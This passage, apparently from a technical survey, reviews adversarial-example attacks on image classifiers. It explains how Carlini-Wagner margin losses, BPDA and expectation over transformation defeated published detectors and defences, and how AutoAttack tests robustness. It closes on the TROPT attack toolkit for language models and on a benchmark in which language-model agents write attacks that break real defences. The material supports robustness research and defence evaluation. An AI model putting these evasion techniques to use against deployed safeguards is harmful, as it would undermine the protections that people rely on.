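| Best attack for that distance | 92.9 | 97.6 |
| Iterated gradient attack | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 81.8 | 63.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| Single gradient step | 37.9 | 62.9 |

The 2016 ranking has since reversed. In L∞, the iterated gradient-sign attack scored over 30 points higher than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was among the five worst and did no better than a single-step attack with a search over ε. ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack took 2,314 seconds in a test where the fastest single-step code took under eight. In L2, the Carlini-Wagner attack was still far better than a single-step attack, but it fell outside the top five, where DDN and APGD tied for first.

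Much of this comes from the limit on computation, which is far below what the attack normally uses. Cinà and colleagues had to cut the number of steps to fit the whole search over c within that limit. The L∞ attack is affected most, because its threshold must be reduced dozens of times to reach a competitive distance. AdvLib's version fooled one adversarially trained network on every image but scored only 0.6%, so the changes it submitted must have been very large. The ranking is good evidence that these attacks are inefficient by current standards, but weak evidence about the distances they would reach with their original settings.

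The L2 attack also performs better on some networks than its average score suggests. On the undefended network, AdvLib's version scored 96.0 and DDN scored 98.0. On a network with a certified defence, AdvLib's version scored 58.2 and DDN scored 88.7. Carlini and Wagner developed their attack on undefended and distilled networks, and it needs more tuning on other networks than the newer attacks do.

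An attack's score depends almost as much on the code as on the algorithm. Average L2 scores for the Carlini-Wagner attack ranged from about 65 to 82 across five libraries. ART's version computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so it completes fewer steps before reaching the limit. The gap was even larger for APGD on ImageNet in L∞, where the original code scored 39.1 and AdvLib's scored 97. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib's used DLR, but something else in the original code probably went wrong on ImageNet, because the same two versions scored within about two points of each other on CIFAR-10.

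In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues moved from ranking single attacks to comparing sets of them. They compared their sets of minimum-distortion attacks with AutoAttack on 13 networks that they had not used to choose the sets. For L2, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 networks with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For L1, their sets needed 12,000 passes to match or beat it on all 13, and for L∞ they did so on at most 10. Minimum-distortion attacks are therefore competitive again, with a number of passes that an evaluator can set in advance, although the competitive versions no longer search over c.

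### A comparison on medical images

People outside this field still use both of the 2016-era attacks, often together. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) tested a network that judges the quality of CT scans. The scans show a plastic test object containing small cylinders. The network rates how confident a human would be that a cylinder is present, on a scale from 0 to 3, and estimates the cylinder's position. Hospitals could use such ratings to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable image.

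Fast gradient sign's success rate for changing the rating rose to about 75% at budgets between 0.002 and 0.05, where the changes to the images were still invisible. Its success rate for shifting the position reached about 42% at moderate budgets. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack changed the rating for 52% of images and the position for 55%. Balli and colleagues conclude that it succeeds less often than fast gradient sign but makes subtler changes to the images.

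The lower rate of 52% should have been a warning, because Balli and colleagues' L2 attack had no limit on distance and so should succeed on every image that fast gradient sign can fool at any budget. Their search failed on many images for which adversarial examples exist. The likely cause is the network's output, a single number between 0 and 1 with no logits behind it for separate classes. They converted this number into four artificial scores and applied the margin loss to them. Rounding a continuous output into classes can easily leave an attack with little or no gradient.

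The artificial scores also changed the meaning of κ. They could not differ by more than about 0.5, so the success rate stayed level until κ reached that value and then dropped sharply.

This affects the defence that Balli and colleagues propose. After they trained the network on adversarial examples, the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate on the ratings fell from 52% to 7%, which they present as a strong improvement. But fast gradient sign still changed the ratings of about 60% of images at a budget of 0.1, and an L2 attack that worked properly would have found adversarial examples for at least those images. The training did help against small changes, since fast gradient sign almost never succeeded at budgets below about 0.01, but the 7% success rate is so low mostly because the Carlini-Wagner attack's search failed.

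## How margin-based attacks were used to test later defences

After 2016, research groups often tested new defences with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and several reported that their defences withstood it. Many had run the attack unchanged, so it searched for a small change that would fool the classifier but ignored any detector that rejected suspicious images or filter that cleaned them. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, has to include those parts in its loss and sometimes needs another way to compute a gradient.

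### Ten detectors

By 2017 many defenders had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. That year Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used their targeted L2 attack and assumed three levels of knowledge:

- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker fools the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
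- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool it and the classifier together.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The attacker trains a copy, attacks that, and relies on transfer.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against a zero-knowledge attacker. One detector, which reads a network's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made with fast gradient sign or JSMA. But against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images.

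The attack evaded all ten detectors when the attacker had perfect knowledge of them. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Attackers with limited knowledge also succeeded, usually with somewhat more distortion.

The attack on a detector by Gong, Wang and Ku shows how the loss has to change. Their detector is a second network, trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST when the attack ignored it. To include it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier's N logits and the detector's raw score D(x), which is positive when the detector flags an image, into a single classifier with one extra class:

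G(x)ᵢ = Zᵢ(x) for each of the N ordinary classes
G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x) for the extra class

The extra class has the largest score when D(x) is positive, and the label is still the highest-scoring ordinary class when D(x) is negative. The attacker can then run the original attack on G instead of Z, with the same margin loss.

Suppose the attack targets the second of three classes and has reached logits of 8, 9 and 2. The classifier already outputs the target class, so the original margin loss with κ = 0 would be zero. But if D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so the loss is 4.5 and the attack continues. Once D(x) falls to −0.2, the extra class scores only 7.2. The target class then has the highest score, and the image fools both networks.

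Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear in the logits, which avoids the difficulty with c that the probability-based losses of 2016 had. (The formula does need the largest logit to be positive. If it were −2 and D(x) were 0.5, the extra class would score −3 and the alarm would have no effect. Adding a constant to every logit first would prevent this.)

The attack on G succeeded every time. On MNIST the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it, and on CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%. The limited-knowledge figures are for a very similar defence, which retrains the classifier itself with an extra class for adversarial examples. Images made on a copy of the network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, at an average distortion of 5.3. Transfer already required a distortion of 5.1 without the defence, so hiding the parameters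 increased the distortion the attacker needed far more than the defence did.

The next table gives the average L2 distortion of the perfect-knowledge attacks on five of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network, reading the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network, reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
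| Similarity to training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The dropout detector was the hardest to beat overall. It runs the network 30 times with dropout left on and rejects the image if the output probabilities vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added an extra class, as before, using this variation in place of D(x). The attack mostly failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attributed this to the loss, which now depended on variation in probabilities and so brought back the difficulty with c.

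They then dropped the detector's formula from the loss. If every randomly thinned version of the network assigns the input to the target class, the outputs will hardly vary. So they fixed several random versions, computed the ordinary margin loss on each, and minimised the sum. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, though the changes were still too small to see. Testing with only the first loss would have made the defence seem far more secure than it was.

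Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ordered by how much they vary across a dataset. Adversarial MNIST images contained unusual amounts of the patterns that varied least. These patterns consisted mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in MNIST but which the attack had brightened slightly. On CIFAR-10, the method showed no detectable difference between adversarial and original images. The detector that measured similarity to training images also failed on CIFAR-10, rating 80% of adversarial examples as more natural than the originals.

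### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trained its defence only on clean images, to avoid depending on any particular attack. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. If an autoencoder reproduces an image badly, a detector rejects the image. Otherwise a "reformer" passes the autoencoder's version to the classifier, because the reconstruction should remove any small adversarial change. Meng and Chen claimed security only against an attacker who knows the classifier and that MagNet is in use, but not the autoencoders' parameters.

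Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, all different from the defender's 16. They then minimised:

‖x′ − x‖² + c·Σⱼ f(Rⱼ(x′)) + d·Σⱼ (Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ)⁺

Here f is the margin loss, Rⱼ is one of the attacker's reformers, and Dⱼ is a detector that rejects images scoring above τⱼ. The second sum is zero once every detector accepts the image. A binary search sets c and d together.

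The attackers helped the images transfer to the defender's autoencoders by setting κ to 1 and making their own detectors stricter than the defender's, so that they rejected 1% of clean images rather than 0.1%. The attack reached the target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

In the same short paper, Carlini and Wagner broke two other defences with much less work. One trains on noisy images and caps the output of each unit, and the unmodified L2 attack beat it every time. The other, APE-GAN, cleans images with a generator network. They defeated it by computing the margin loss on the cleaned image. They estimate that all three defences increase distortion by about 30%, but their averages range from 6% for APE-GAN on MNIST to 67% for APE-GAN on CIFAR-10.

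### Obfuscated gradients

In all these cases the attacker could still compute a useful gradient with the right loss, but many of the next defences prevented this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of each had either claimed it was secure against white-box attacks or tested it against them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for a kind of gradient masking that results from how the defence is built. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

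Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical instability.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, which acts like one extremely deep network.

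A margin loss does not solve any of these problems. It worked against distilled networks because their gradients vanished between the logits and the loss, where a margin loss could restore them. In most of the 2018 defences, the problem arose between the pixels and the logits, which changing the loss does not affect.

Thermometer encoding is an example of a shattered gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes any entry, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere.

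Athalye and colleagues handled such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the substitute for entry k is x − k/10, cut off at 0 and 1, which rises steadily once the pixel value x passes the threshold. (The published formula rounds this ramp down to recover the encoding, but it should round up. For a pixel value of 0.66, the ramp for entry 1 is 0.56, and the entry itself is 1.) If a defence only cleans an image slightly, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged.

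Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked defences that relied on randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. One such defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its inventors had considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, but averaging reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

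The table lists all seven defences. Their accuracies were measured on different datasets and with different distortion limits, so they show how well each defence resisted attack under its own test conditions but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Obstacle | Method of attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | step function | BPDA | 0% |
| Image transformations | steps without a derivative, randomness | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
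| Local intrinsic dimensionality | nearest-neighbour search | high-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomness | averaged gradients | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | very deep computation | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | very deep computation | BPDA | 55% |

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's neighbours are spread around it. Its inventors tested it as a detector by adding a detection penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective, and the attack never succeeded. The penalty's gradient was misleading because the nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples, the kind that a large κ produces. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of clean images.

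The penalty form also reappeared in the work on Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator network G can produce. The attackers searched over the generator's input z, minimising ‖G(z) − x‖² + c·ℓ(G(z)), where ℓ is a loss for misclassification. This is the old objective with a new change of variables. Because G can produce every image the attack finds, the attack would defeat a version of the defence that found the nearest image exactly. Defense-GAN finds it only approximately and alters the adversarial example in the process, so the attackers used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

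Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate.

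Several of the original evaluations contained these signs. In Defense-GAN's evaluation, the Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on distortion, yet it fooled the strongest version of the network less than 5% of the time. The low figure meant that the search had failed, as it had in the unlimited attacks on distilled networks.

Two defences in the study did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger one, from Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding to the same training reduced accuracy to 30%, probably because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding obstructed.

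### Thirteen defences and the choice of loss

By 2020, inventors tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack of their own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, most of which had been tested this way. Using existing techniques, the team reduced each defence's accuracy well below the published figure or evaded its detector. In their view, the inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

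Their main advice is to use a loss that is easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. (They maximise the loss, so the signs are the reverse of those in the 2016 attack.) If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can miss the strongest attack.

One of the 13 defences trains a separate detector hᵢ for each class and outputs the class whose detector scores highest, if that score is high enough. Its inventors attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes, which can increase without changing the label. For example, if the true class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, adding 4 to every score raises the loss from 3 to 7, but the true class still scores highest. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised a targeted margin, hₜ minus the highest other score. If the target is the class that scored 3, this margin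 stays at −2 when all the scores rise together. Once the target led by a small amount κ, they switched to raising hₜ alone so that the defence would not reject the image for low confidence. They ran this attack for every wrong class and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

They recommend such "multi-targeted" attacks in general, because a good targeted loss is often easier to write than an untargeted one. They also advise against adding extra terms to the loss. One defence's inventors had summed four unweighted losses, which an optimiser is unlikely to lower all at once.

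The margin loss helped break a defence that combines many networks through an error-correcting code. The defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at an L∞ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey and no classifier should do better than guessing. Its implementation applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. At a limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Attacks that targeted each wrong class, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

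Another defence resembled distillation, with its largest logit usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had been enough to break distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence assigns an image to the class whose fixed centre is closest to the network's output. When the attackers directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre, accuracy fell below 0.5%. They left the margin loss as an exercise for the reader, so it is unclear whether it would have worked as well.

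A third case shows that a large gap between losses can be a sign of a faulty attack. One group had found that projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues expected a difference of a few points at most, so they read the code and found that the group had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. The size of the cross-entropy gradient can range from 10⁻⁵ or less up to 1, while the margin's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. Without the sign, cross-entropy steps were often far too small, and the margin loss did better because its steadier gradient compensated for the error.

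Standard attacks sometimes produced examples that were easy to detect. One detector adds random noise to an image and checks how the gaps between logits change. Carlini-Wagner examples with a low κ lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often moves them back across it. Projected gradient descent makes examples with abnormally high confidence, which the detector also flags. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a clean image from another class and minimised the squared difference between its logits and those of the adversarial example. The resulting examples had ordinary confidence and an ordinary response to noise. Averaging this squared difference over random noise reduced the detection rate to zero, compared with a published rate of 71.4%.

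Some defences could be broken without a carefully designed loss. For a defence that compresses images before classifying them, the attackers ran the original Carlini-Wagner L0 attack on the compression step and the classifier together. It changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as on an undefended network. Against a group of networks trained to differ in their predictions, tripling the step size of an ordinary attack cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. In another case, a loss that the attackers knew to be inconsistent still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

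They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences.

### Guidelines and AutoAttack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2019 by Carlini, Athalye and others, turned much of this experience into guidelines for defenders. Tramèr and colleagues take several checks from these guidelines. Defenders should attack the complete defence rather than only show that it repairs images made to fool an undefended network. They should plot accuracy over a range of distortions, which helps to expose masked gradients. They should also run attacks with more iterations and more random starts to see whether accuracy keeps falling.

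Athalye and colleagues had already asked defenders to state exactly what the attacker knows, to make claims that others can test, and to release their code and trained models. They also recommended combining attacks image by image. If one attack succeeds on half of the test images and another succeeds on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy when reported alone, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on every image.

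AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, applies this rule with four fixed attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with the rescaled margin loss, aimed at individual wrong classes
- FAB, a minimum-distortion attack that, like DeepFool, steps towards a linear estimate of the decision boundary
- Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The user does not have to choose a step size or adjust any other setting. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from recent papers and found that all but one had lower accuracy than published, often by more than ten percentage points.

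Using several attacks matters because they fail for different reasons. On a distilled network, for example, APGD fails with cross-entropy but succeeds with the rescaled margin. Square Attack can still work when a defence has shattered the network's gradients.

But AutoAttack is a fixed test, and a defender can mistake it for an adaptive one, as others had done with the Carlini-Wagner attack. For example, its losses contain no term for a separate detector, so it can produce images that fool the classifier but are rejected by the detector. A defence that scores well against AutoAttack could still fail against an attacker who accounts for the detector. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, to run alongside attacks designed for that defence.

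It is still the usual test in 2026. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard evaluation protocol and the default benchmark for defences. The defence proposed in that paper changes only how the network trains and adds no detector or random step when the network is in use, so a fixed set of attacks is a more reasonable test of it than of most of the defences that Tramèr's group broke.

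Margin losses have also spread to attacks on language models. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) offers a toolkit for these attacks with 16 losses, some computed from the logits.

### Can a language model design the attack?

Even if no fixed program can adapt to every defence, a language model might, by reading the defence's code and writing its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for measuring this ability. It contains 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. A language-model agent, with tools to edit files and run code, has to alter 1,000 images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

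The agent's four tasks, in order, are to get the defence to run on an image, make the computation differentiable, try a single gradient-sign step, and extend that step to an iterative attack.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercise defences (75%) but only 13% of the 51 real ones. The count behind the 13% is uncertain because the paper gives it as 6 in one place and 9 in another. The model's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 13 of the 24 exercises and 11 of the 51 real defences (about 21%).

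Most attempts failed before the agent chose a loss function. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. The single gradient step worked on 13 and the iterative attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. The agent never found a way around obfuscated gradients that survived the first three tasks.

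Carlini and colleagues conclude that results on tidy exercises can greatly overstate what an agent can do with real research code. The success rates of 13% and 21% are for models from early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are not good estimates of what agents can do now.
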